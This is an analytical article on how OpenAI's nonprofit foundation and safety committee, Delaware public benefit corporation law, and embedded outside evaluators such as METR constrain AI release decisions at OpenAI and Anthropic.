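OpenAI's nonprofit kept considerable power when the company restructured in October 2025. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

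On paper, people outside management have more power to stop a model at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI's committee could order the two-month delay in the example, while Anthropic's trust would have to find directors who agreed with it and win a vote.

But the committee has to choose to use that power. Normally, an internal group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 in response to concerns from its own researchers. That is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that the committee would overrule Altman if he wanted to go ahead.

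Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement was stronger than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have given out grants. But she thought it would be hard for directors with both roles "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

OpenAI has kept some safety roles separate from its commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and can observe the commercial board's meetings but not vote.

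The foundation itself has a large financial stake in OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured, a 2% fall in the company's value would have cut the foundation's assets by $2.6 billion. The directors wouldn't lose money personally, but they would have less to give to medical research and other causes. Anthropic's trustees have no such fund to protect, but they have much less power than the foundation, which can stop a release.

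The foundation's authority may also change before OpenAI goes public. A critic of its structure told Fortune that if investors dislike the arrangement, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. Investors accepted Anthropic's founder control and trust without much difficulty, so a low valuation for OpenAI would not necessarily result from its governance.

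### What public benefit corporation law requires

Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

The law lets directors give up profit for that purpose but doesn't specify how much. Suppose delaying a model's release by two months would cost shareholders $10 billion and prevent $30 billion in expected harm to outsiders. Directors who chose the delay would have strong legal protection. Directors who carefully considered the same figures and released the model would probably be protected too, because Delaware law generally protects an informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest unless no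 sensible person could approve it.

Under Delaware law, owning stock in a public benefit corporation also does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing these interests. A founder with $20 billion in shares can therefore vote on whether to postpone a model without breaking this rule. The legal definition of a conflict is much narrower than the ordinary one.

People harmed by a model also cannot sue directors for balancing their interests badly, because only shareholders can bring that kind of case. In a listed company, they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price, that was about 24,000 shares. Many employees own that much, but they would have to sue their own employer to enforce a duty that the courts have hardly tested.

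The law makes the most difference when a company is for sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, uses Twitter as an example. Its directors had a duty to judge Elon Musk's high offer mainly by what it paid shareholders. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they might have had to consider other interests too. Anthropic's directors would have good legal grounds to refuse a high offer from a buyer with poor safety standards.

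For everyday releases, the law mostly protects directors who already want to be careful. Sarah Kreps, who runs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, said the real test would come when serving the public became costly. She also warned that leaders in Silicon Valley may be so sure their work benefits humanity that they never ask how to measure the benefit. A director with that certainty could sincerely weigh every interest and still approve almost anything.

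### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies in late 2026. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six people from the nonprofit METR had access much like an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is willing to do this alone but wants the rest of its plan for slowing AI development to apply to the whole industry.

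OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI.

Evaluators with this access can examine evidence that a system card leaves out. They might find that a company ran a test five times and published only the best result. They may also hear about problems from employees, although the dispute over Tomek Korbak's contact with METR could make OpenAI's staff wary of talking.

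Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's evaluators publish independently, though the company can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction. If an evaluator finished a critical report ten days before a launch and agreed to wait 30 days to publish it, customers would be using the model for 20 days before the report came out.

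An evaluator's independence also depends on where its income comes from. METR has had a policy of not accepting payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has taken free model access and computing credits. This policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' permission to do its work, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator that hopes for paid contracts from developers has a further reason to do so.

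Comparing METR to a bank examiner overstates METR's power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its behaviour, but METR has no such legal authority over Anthropic or OpenAI. It can publish a warning, and the company can release the model anyway.

An evaluator's warning would be more effective if it went straight to people who can act on it. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but it needs reliable information to decide when to do so. Anthropic's trustees need the same information to judge whether their directors are doing a good job. Companies could require embedded evaluators to report to these bodies before each major launch, without first clearing the report with the executives who set the launch date.
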